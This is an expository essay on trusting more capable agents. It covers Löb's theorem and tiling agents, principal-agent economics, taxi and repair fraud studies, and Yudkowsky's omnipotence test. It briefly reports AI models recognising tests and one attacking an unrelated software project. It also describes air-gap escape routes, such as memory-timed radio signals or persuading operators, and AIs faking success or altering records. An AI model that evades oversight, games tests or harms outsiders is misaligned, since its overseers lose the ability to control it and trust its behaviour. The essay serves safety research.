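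For a plan in the open world, people may not know what the statement should include. Early refrigerators and air conditioners used gases that could poison people or catch fire. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which did neither and passed the tests that people cared about at the time. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer, and a longer list of tests would have helped only if someone had thought to include effects on ozone.

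Reading a proof has no side effects of this kind, but running it as code can. Buzzard opened 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because the code could in theory have deleted his files.

Checking one answer also reveals little about the agent's other answers. OpenAI's release included many proofs with Lean code, but a sign error has since led the company to retract three of the papers without it. A valid proof is not much evidence of honesty either, since Lean accepts it regardless of who wrote it or why. Similarly, a prover who has truthfully shown that two graphs differ may bluff about the next pair, so the checker has to repeat the test with new coin tosses.

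## Approving an agent without foreseeing its actions

A designer has to decide whether to run an agent before it has done anything, unlike someone who checks an answer after the agent has produced it. The designer's one decision covers everything the agent will later do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to build or trust an agent whose exact actions one cannot foresee.

As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* notes, Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what it would play against Kasparov or how he would reply. A program that rewrites its own code, or writes its own replacement, faces the same problem if the new version is to be more competent than the old one. Similarly, a chess player considering whether to think for another minute can't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

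One standard way to plan is backward induction. The planner works out the best action in every situation that could arise at the last step, uses the results to find the best actions at the step before, and continues back to the present. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that a program able to do this for its successor would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter. They made the same complaint about a broader theory in a later report. According to its abstract, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability), also fails to reflect Vinge's Principle.

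### Statements about every action at once

Researchers who study self-modifying programs follow a rule about how a designer may describe a successor. According to Arbital, the successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "every" and "some". Compare two statements about Deep Blue:

- In this position it will move its rook, and that is a good move.
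- Whatever move it makes, in any position, it will make only if its search rated that move highest.

The programmers would have had to play as well as Deep Blue to supply a statement of the first kind for every position. They could establish the second by reading the code, but it doesn't imply good play on its own. To expect good play, they also needed to believe that the search's ratings were a good guide to winning, which is another general statement and is harder to support.

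Some general statements about a program's behavior are easy to guarantee because the program can enforce them. Suppose a chess program's last step before playing a move is to check it against a list of the legal moves, and the program plays the first move on the list if its choice isn't there. Anyone who understands this step can be sure the program will never play an illegal move, even if nobody understands the rest.

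### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback, which is a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

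The proof has to be in some fixed theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If everything T proves is true, the agent will never choose an action with lower expected utility than the fallback. A designer who believes this about T can therefore approve the agent without knowing what the suggester will propose.

Now suppose that the agent itself wants to approve a successor of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. Call an action good if it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent has to repeat the designer's argument inside T:

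1. Whatever the successor does, either it takes the fallback or it has a proof in T that its action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can prove the first line from the successor's code. (It also has to prove that the successor's fallback is no worse than its own.) If the agent knew which action the successor would take and had the proof, it could check that proof instead of using the second line. But it can't foresee the action, so it needs the second line for every possible action at once.

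Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the argument fails at this step. They were studying "tiling agents", which build successors very similar to themselves, like repeated tiles on a floor. They named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let G be any claim, such as "this action achieves the goal". Löb's theorem covers any theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

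If T proves "if T proves G, then G", then T proves G.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Logicians can construct S to be equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then G". Suppose T proves "if T proves G, then G".

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because confirming a proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with S gives G. So if T proves S, T proves G.
2. T is strong enough to carry out the first step itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves G".
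3. By the assumption, T can go from "T proves G" to G. So T proves "if T proves S, then G", which is equivalent to S.
4. T has now proved S, so by the first step it proves G.

By the theorem, T can prove that its proofs of G are reliable only if it can already prove G. If T proved the second line of the agent's argument for every action, it would prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies.

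Kurt Gödel had already proved the special case where G is "0 = 1". If T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Adding the second line to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory that can be used to justify trusting T's proofs, but not its own. An agent using the stronger theory could therefore approve a successor that used T, but not one that also used the stronger theory.

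The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, and is little evidence of whether the successor is safe. Even if every theorem of ZFC about the successor's actions is true and every action it takes is good, an agent that relies on ZFC can't approve the successor by this argument.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine also can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine might accept a proof of anything, and so might happen to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

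### The button that never gets pressed

Too much trust causes problems even without the formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find an argument that the button will still get pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

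An agent that relies on ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its later self's arguments are reliable. It therefore has no proof that waiting is as good as pressing, so it falls back on pressing the button. This inability is the Löbian obstacle, and removing it carelessly could bring the paradox back. According to the online post *Vingean Reflection*, this happens with one proposed solution, Marcello's Waterfall, but not with another, parametric polymorphism, which relies on the fact that an agent and its successor make their proofs at different times.

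### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent using T7 can trust the proofs of a successor using T6, which can trust the proofs of a successor using T5.

However, this agent and its successors can make only seven such rewrites before they reach T0, where the list has no weaker theory for them to trust. Starting with T1000 would allow a thousand. Each successor can also prove fewer truths in principle than the one before, although it may find proofs much faster.

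Alexander (2020) argued for a more general result about machines that are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true. If one such machine creates another without outside help, and knows that its creation is truthful, then the creator must be more intelligent than its creation in a certain formal sense. At least in the chain of theories, an agent that is stronger in this sense isn't necessarily more competent in practice. A successor using T6 could take a second to find a proof that its predecessor would have needed years to find.

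In a better solution, an agent trusts its successor only on claims that a condition holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately. An example is "at no time does the AI destroy the world". In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, all with only true theorems, in which each can prove that the next is reliable about such claims. An agent can use these theories to justify rewrites indefinitely.

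"The button will eventually get pressed" is not a claim of this form, since no check up to a fixed time could refute it. The argument for waiting therefore can't rely on it. To bring expected utility into the permitted form, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight. If the weight halves at each step, everything after the first 20 steps carries less than a millionth of the total, so the agent can bound what it doesn't calculate. This weighting also makes pressing the button later worth less.

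### Probability in place of proof

Real agents are rarely certain, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Some problems of self-reference remain, however. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early system using probabilities instead of proofs suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Armstrong didn't prove that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

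Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to provide such a result in *Understanding Trust*. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves and so has no motive to change them.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories would, if it could, rewrite itself to pay. Without that rewrite, it will refuse once the coin has landed heads, because paying then only loses it $10.

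Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself.

In Dai's second version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value. But this agent settles every future choice in one calculation, so it never has to trust a choice it can't foresee.

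Dai's first version comes closer to Vingean reflection. It chooses one action at a time while unsure what it will choose in other situations, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent makes the same choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and receives $10 for pressing a green button both times, $5 for pressing a red button both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to pressing red the other time, pressing red is worth 5*q* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). It will press red whenever *q* is above 2/3, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much.

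The main theorem rules out such traps with five assumptions:

- Forcing a later action through self-modification is worth exactly as much as learning that the later self would take that action anyway.
- Each modification changes only one choice and can't force further modifications.
- The agent is certain that its later self will choose by the same rule, but needn't know what it will choose.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one that looks best in combination with its present action.
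- The agent expects the best later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as any specific choice it could force now.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose its later self will have three options, which the agent now values at 5, 6 and 8. Forcing one of them is worth at most 8. By the last assumption, leaving the choice open is worth at least 8, so forcing it has no advantage. If the agent expected its later self to achieve only 7, it would rather force the option worth 8.

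The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that it is rather strong, because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is. They compare this with knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. It also resembles the confident part of Vingean uncertainty, the belief that Deep Blue's next move will be good. A club player can base that belief on Deep Blue's record, whereas the theorem assumes the agent's knowledge without giving evidence for it.

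The theorem also leaves out most of what makes successors hard to trust. The later self uses the same beliefs and goal as the present one, so a person can't use the result to decide whether to trust an AI whose goal may differ from theirs. An agent with a harmful goal could satisfy all five assumptions and would then have no motive to change that goal. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose reasoning improves as they think longer, either. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and offer only conjectures about how to extend them to such agents.

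*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up paper, weakens the last assumption. If the agent may underestimate its later choice by up to ε, then it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The paper then describes conditions under which the average error of an agent that learns from experience shrinks to zero in the long run.

A shrinking average still permits serious errors. Suppose an agent makes an error of size 1 at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million steps it has made seven, an average of 0.000007 per step, and the average will keep falling although the errors never stop. One of them might be a modification the agent can't undo. Demski and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn from experience whether permanent changes to itself are good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

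### Training and testing instead of proof

An obvious objection to this research is that developers don't prove that today's AI systems are safe. They train a neural network, test it, and release it if the results are good enough. No step requires the network to prove anything about its successor, so Löb's theorem never comes up.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle is an urgent practical problem, but developers who rely on tests still need Vingean reflection. They have seen the system act in a finite number of cases and are approving what it will do in others, so they rely on a general statement such as "in cases like these, it will behave as it did in the tests". Deep Blue's programmers relied on similar statements, which were partly supported by the code.

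Statistics can partly support such a statement. If a system fails in 0.3% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. A developer who sees 1,000 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but a 0.3% rate would produce 3,000 failures over a million uses. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

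These figures also assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. The smallest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained played much worse when the pieces started in shuffled positions. An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 5.5 may have done in the simulations that followed the AISI incident.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough. They want designers to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why they should expect it to succeed. They use computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal program would search the tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein think it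 would have been hard to justify confidence in a chess program's rules of thumb before someone understood how that ideal program would work.

The chess networks that play without search are evidence against the strongest form of this view. Nobody can explain most of their moves, yet their results justify confidence that they will beat an average player in an ordinary game. As the shuffled positions show, a theory might add a reason to expect good play, or not to expect it, in positions unlike those in the tests.

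### Trained proposals and proved limits

Designers can also combine training with proof. Fallenstein and Soares's agent doesn't need a trustworthy suggester, so the suggester could be a trained network that nobody understands. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for self-modifying programs. A language model or a person suggests a change and supplies a proof that the change has some required property. A small, trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid.

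Amin's working example modifies an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Each change must be a conservative extension, which roughly means it can add new behaviour but not alter existing behaviour. One admissible change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24 while "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof can exist for it.

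The rules for admitting changes can themselves change, but only with permission from the level above. Lean's proof checker stays outside the system, so the interpreter never has to prove that the checker is reliable, a step that Löb's theorem would block. People vouch for the checker instead, much as mathematicians do when they accept a proof in Lean.

This arrangement guarantees only what someone has been able to state. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an AI general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would have to run a whole war and devise strategies its makers had never considered. Its makers would first have to state which strategies it may use, including ones they can't imagine.

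## What delegation to human experts shows

People let doctors, pilots and engineers make important decisions for them every day, usually without knowing what those experts will decide. An optimist about AI could build an argument on this:

1. Clients can't predict their experts' choices.
2. The results are mostly good anyway.
3. Whatever makes them good would also work with AI systems smarter than any person.

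If all three premises hold, people can manage a smarter agent without predicting its actions.

The first premise is true of most individual clients. An airline passenger doesn't know when the pilot will change altitude, or why. But other pilots often do, and after an accident investigators can judge each decision. Every human expert has peers, who set examinations, inspect work and testify in court. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning is safer because other surgeons can. An AI that became better at surgery than every person would have no human peers to check it.

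The second premise has strong support where everyone can see a failure. Fatal accidents happen on fewer than one in a million airline flights. It is harder to tell how many operations were unnecessary, because a patient who recovers may credit the surgeon whether or not the operation was needed. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors and their families may be healthier or more wary of surgery, but they may also be harder to talk into an operation they don't need.

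To judge the third premise, we need to know why trusting experts works at all.

### Grounds for trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. The physicists relied on each other much as a patient relies on a doctor.

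The layperson still has to choose whom to believe. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice facing two experts who disagree. She can look at how they argue, what other experts think, their credentials, any signs of bias, and their track records. Goldman thought track records might be her best evidence. She may not understand an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether an eclipse happens at the predicted time, much as anyone can check Cole's factors by multiplying them.

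He also warned against simply counting the experts on each side. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. Their agreement counts for more if some of them would have noticed a mistake and said so.

Track records and credentials are mostly evidence that an expert is competent. Liability and shared interests give clients reason to expect the expert to use that competence for them. A surgeon can lose her licence, an engineer can be sued, and a pilot is on the plane with the passengers.

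### Total trust

Suppose a patient thinks she is equally likely to have illness A or illness B. She believes her doctor will be 90% sure of A if she has A, and 80% sure of B if she has B. The value of a drug to her would be 10 if she has A and -30 if she has B.

If she decides for herself, she will refuse the drug, because it is worth (10 − 30)/2 = −10 on average. Suppose instead that she lets the doctor decide, and the doctor wants what is best for her. If she has A, the doctor will estimate the drug's value at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and prescribe it. If she has B, the doctor will estimate it at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22 and won't prescribe it. Delegating is therefore worth 10/2 = 5 on average.

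The doctor can still make mistakes. If the harm in the bad case were 100, the doctor would withhold the drug even from a patient with A, whom it would help. But this patient would have refused it anyway, so she loses nothing by delegating. Whatever the harms and benefits, she never expects to do worse by letting this doctor decide.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this attitude to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that a client will be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when she has what they call total trust in the expert:

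E_client(X | E_expert(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Here X is any quantity, such as the benefit of a drug, E is a person's estimate of it, and *t* is any threshold. If the client learned only that the expert's estimate was at least *t*, hers would also become at least *t*.

Total trust is a weaker condition than the endorsement in Demski's definition of agency, which requires the observer to adopt exactly the probability she hears. When the patient learns that her doctor is 90% sure she has A, she becomes completely sure, because the doctor would have given a different figure if the patient had B. Total trust therefore allows experts to doubt themselves more than their clients do.

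The standard for delegating to an expert is still demanding. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a client trusts an expert about every yes-or-no claim but should not let the expert decide. In a medical version, a patient has one of three illnesses, and she gives them probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A treatment would leave her 29 units better off if she has the first, but 3 or 13 units worse off if she has the second or third. The expert would choose the treatment whichever illness she had, yet by her own probabilities it would leave her 0.26 units worse off on average.

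Few clients trust anyone about everything. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust in an expert about a single quantity amounts to expecting the expert's estimate to be more accurate than one's own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A client can therefore trust a weather forecaster about rain without trusting him on other subjects.

The theorem describes what it means to trust an expert, but doesn't show whether the expert deserves that trust. A patient who wrongly believes a quack is accurate may still satisfy the condition. The theorem also assumes that the expert decides according to the client's values.

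### Experts with aims of their own

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of shared values. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob first learns one of the two numbers that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to gain an extra 4 or lose an extra 3 if the box is opened, and he knows which before he decides. Because he takes this into account, letting him decide lowers Alice's average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

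Bob might still have been worth employing if his private stake had been smaller, just as a good financial adviser can be worth an unwelcome fee. Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating some kinds of decision can be reasonable even when the agent's values differ considerably from the client's. Delegating every kind of decision is reasonable only if the client would agree with nearly all the agent's preferences once she knew its beliefs and values.

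They also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options open to it. In their example, Bob has exactly the same beliefs and values as Alice, but she can open only three kinds of box, worth 0.67 on average, while he can open five, worth 1.9 on average. She therefore gains from his help although he is no wiser. A wider reach can also include much worse options. A doctor's reach is fairly narrow and familiar, so patients can more easily know what they are delegating.

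### Taxis, computers and teeth

Track records are least useful when clients can't judge a service even after receiving it. Economists call such a service a credence good. The seller may overtreat, by providing more than the client needs, or overcharge, by billing for more than the client received. Car repairs are an example, but a mechanic who replaces a good part may be careless or overcautious rather than dishonest. Balafoutas and his colleagues therefore studied taxi rides in Athens, where a detour is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

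In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas et al., 2013), five researchers posing as passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. In groups of three, they took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination. The first passenger named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but said he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so speaking English suggested that he, unlike the other two, didn't know them. In the first 174 rides, a small GPS device recorded each route so that the researchers could measure detours and calculate the correct fare.

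| Passenger | Detours | Share who paid too much for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Greek speaker who seemed to know Athens | Very few | About 5% |
| Greek speaker who didn't know Athens | About twice as long | About 5% |
| English speaker who didn't know Athens | About twice as long | About 20% |

Most drivers were honest. In the first 174 rides, passengers travelled an average of 12.9 kilometres, one of which was unnecessary. Drivers in those rides seemed to cheat richer-looking passengers more, but *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), the published version of the study, reports no effect of income.

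A passenger who was sure of reaching the destination would have been right, even with a dishonest driver. But the driver also wanted a higher fare and could pursue it in any way that still got the passenger there. So a client who can be confident of one result can't assume they will get everything else they care about.

*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) analyses 256 rides from a second experiment. All the passengers said they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. Half added that their employer would refund the fare. These passengers were about 13% more likely to pay too much, but their detours were no longer. According to *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (Riley, 2017), the published version covers 400 rides.

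Insurance had a larger effect on computer repairs. In 2016 Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter reported an experiment in which customers took faulty computers to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80% when customers mentioned that an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours. In "Health Services as Credence Goods" (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, perhaps because they had more open appointments to fill.

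Sellers behaved better when customers seemed well informed or were spending their own money. Competition may also help. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used data from the German Automobile Association's checks on garages and found that more intense competition lowered the incentive to cheat.

In Athens, the passengers who spoke English knew as much as the others but seemed to the driver to know less, so appearing able to check was enough to deter some fraud. Balafoutas suggests using this deliberately, for example by mentioning an imaginary doctor in the family. Such a bluff would probably work less well on an agent that could accurately estimate what its client could check.

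These experiments don't refute the second premise, but they do qualify it. Delegation usually serves clients well, but less so when the expert thinks they can't tell good service from bad.

### Do smarter agents cost their clients more?

Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person acting for her the agent. Suppose a principal can't see whether her worker makes an effort. Effort costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%. If she pays only for success, she has to offer at least 20 for the worker to do as well by making an effort (0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8) as by shirking (0.4 × 20 = 8). At 20, she pays 18 on average for effort that costs him 10. The extra 8 is an agency rent, which the worker earns because she can't watch him.

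A more intelligent worker would earn the same 8, since the calculation already assumes that he reasons perfectly. Hanson (2019) makes a similar argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, until people lose control of events. Hanson read him as claiming that agency problems with smarter AI would grow so severe that people would end up worse off.

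Hanson replied that economists had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Their models usually assume "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents", and still predict modest losses. Agents become harder to manage when they can hide more, their results are noisier, nobody can replace them, or they can coordinate. Hanson thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead.

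Hanson also asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He doubts that the child would do better with less capable ministers. But Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III. His case shows that a principal can lose everything when nobody can enforce the arrangement, though one usurpation doesn't show that more capable ministers are worse on average.

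In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reply that economists have hardly studied cases where the agent reasons better than the principal. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers on such cases. A reader pointed out that they didn't describe how they had searched, which makes this hard to check. Small changes in the assumptions of principal-agent models can also change their conclusions.

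Reasoning perfectly is also different from having ideas that the principal lacks. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the worker in the example finds a way to fake success that his employer has never thought of, at a cost of 1. Faking earns him 20 − 1 = 19, more than honest effort, so he fakes success and she pays 20 for nothing. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a more serious example, in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way of doing it would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett thought economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

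A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post was not satisfied with this, arguing that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused many agency problems. The commenter added that supply and demand is also a simple model, and a useful one. The objection is fair for ordinary business, where principals and agents have broadly similar abilities, but it applies less to an agent that can think of many things its principal can't.

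In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong separately objected that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. The rent example shows why punishment matters. If the employer could pay the worker 12 for success and fine him 8 for failure, his average pay for making an effort would be 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10, and the rent would disappear. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AI agents if they find they can't enforce agreements with them. Another reader doubted this, because people might find out too late or decide the benefits were still worth it.

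Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect unusually large agency rents. He worried that AI systems would use ordinary rents to build up wealth and influence, and might later come into conflict with people. Economic models of delegation don't cover what agents do with their earnings.

Hanson is right that the economic literature doesn't show losses growing without limit as agents get smarter. But models that leave out a large gap in ability can't show that losses stay small when the gap is large. The taxi experiments offer a little evidence on this point. The drivers were equally skilled whoever the passenger was, yet losses grew when the drivers believed the passenger knew less.

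### Limiting an agent of unknown aims

Later writers also apply this framework to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines it with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it to analyse AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how to delegate to an AI that may not share one's aims. Suppose a drug would help 40 of 100 patients and harm the other 60, and a hospital lets an AI choose who receives it. The hospital can't check the AI's reasoning but can insist that exactly 25 patients get the drug. With good enough data, an AI that shares the hospital's aims could choose 25 patients whom the drug will help, but a hostile AI could choose 25 whom the drug will harm.

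The hospital can also restrict the data. Suppose the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any whose chance of benefiting is below 20%. A friendly AI can still help 25 patients. A hostile one can at worst choose 25 patients of whom about 5 benefit and 20 suffer, so the net harm falls from 25 patients to 15. Fudenberg and Liang show that when a treatment is more likely to harm than to help, any restriction should limit only evidence of harm.

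The hospital doesn't need to predict which patients the AI will choose, so the model supports the claim that people can sometimes manage a capable agent whose choices they can't predict. But in the model, the AI can only choose patients. An AI that could also alter the records or persuade the staff to ignore the limit would, like the worker who fakes success, have options that the model leaves out.

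### Differences that researchers could measure

The independence of rival advisers is probably the easiest to measure of the ways smarter AI may differ from human experts. Three doctors who are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong on one patient in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they always make the same mistakes. Researchers can give several AI systems the same questions with known answers and count how often they fail together. Copies of one model, or models that learned from the same data, may repeat each other's mistakes, much like the guru's followers. Such tests don't show whether the systems would cooperate against their users when more was at stake. Rivalry can still help when none of the advisers is trustworthy. Fudenberg and Liang cite Collina and colleagues (2025), who found that competition among misaligned AIs can produce results comparable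 to those from working with an aligned one, as long as the AIs are diverse.

Researchers could adapt the Athens experiment to fields such as chess, where the gap in ability is measurable. They could keep the AI the same and vary how much the client knows, or keep the client's knowledge the same and vary the AI. This would show whether losses rise steadily with the gap or jump suddenly. The results would cover only gaps that already exist, so conclusions about larger ones would still be extrapolations.

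Reversibility depends on the action. An engineer can test whether a backup restores a deleted file, and a bank can check how long it has to cancel a payment, but nobody can test whether they can reverse effects they haven't thought of. Human experts earned much of their good record by learning from mistakes that society survived. After air crashes, for example, investigators looked for the causes, and airlines changed their aircraft and training. Herrmann and colleagues note that as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes less useful for learning when to delegate.

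Shared motives are the hardest to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts leave gaps, which culture and law help to fill. A builder who promises to work quickly knows not to take bricks from the neighbour's wall, even if nobody says so. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked an outside software project whose maintainer had no part in its task.

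Researchers can look for such motives by giving an AI a chance to cheat when nobody seems to be watching. The method worked in Athens because the drivers didn't know they were in an experiment, but it works less well with AI models that suspect they are being tested.

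## The omnipotence test and the rule against building an adversary

Researchers who can't measure an AI's motives could try to list the ways it could cause harm and block each one. Vingean uncertainty makes this plan unreliable, because an agent more competent than its designers may find a way that isn't on their list. For example, people in the 11th century who wanted to stop a visitor from our time from cooling a house might have blocked access to cold river water, but the visitor could still have built an air conditioner.

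Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes two ways an AI might communicate from a computer with no internet connection. It could time its use of the computer's memory so that the circuits gave off mobile-phone signals, or it could persuade its operators to connect it. The entry adds that neither is really unexpected, since people have already thought of any strategy they can write down. However many strategies designers list, they can't tell how many they have missed.

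### What the test requires

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. The design passes if they can still expect at least one of these:

- The AI remains aligned, meaning that it still pursues what its designers intended.
- It doesn't cause a catastrophe.
- It fails safely, for example by stopping to ask its users what to do.

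The test is for advanced AI that will act in the real world. If designers predict that such an AI might be destructive with unlimited power, they should treat this as a bug, even if they think the AI will never have that power. Yudkowsky compares them to NASA engineers who find that their code would blow up a rocket's engines if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the code even if they expected no such alignment for a hundred years, because the flaw would show that the code handles some more general case wrongly.

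Even with unlimited computing power, Deep Blue would not have bribed a referee. A program that searched all physical actions for the one most likely to make the officials record a win would play ordinary chess only because it hadn't found anything better. The two programs might play the same moves for years, but the second fails the omnipotence test because its good behaviour depends on its ignorance.

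Yudkowsky recommends listing the kinds of plan an AI may use rather than the kinds it may not. If a discovery makes 1,000 new kinds of plan possible, an AI limited to ten permitted kinds still has only those ten, while an AI with a list of 50 forbidden kinds can use all 1,000 new ones. The permitted kinds have to be narrow, because permission to "write to customers" would also cover a letter that tricked them out of their savings.

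### Who presses pause?

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that might suddenly become more capable. In one design, programmers watch for unexpected gains and pause the AI when they see one. This works only if the AI can't acquire and use a dangerous ability before they react.

Suppose they need ten minutes, and in 1,000 days they have never seen a dangerous gain happen that fast. Laplace's rule of succession, extended to several days, gives a chance of 1,001/1,366, or about 73%, that none will happen in the next 365 days, and so about a 27% chance of at least one. The rule is crude, and it treats every day alike, although the AI may be changing quickly.

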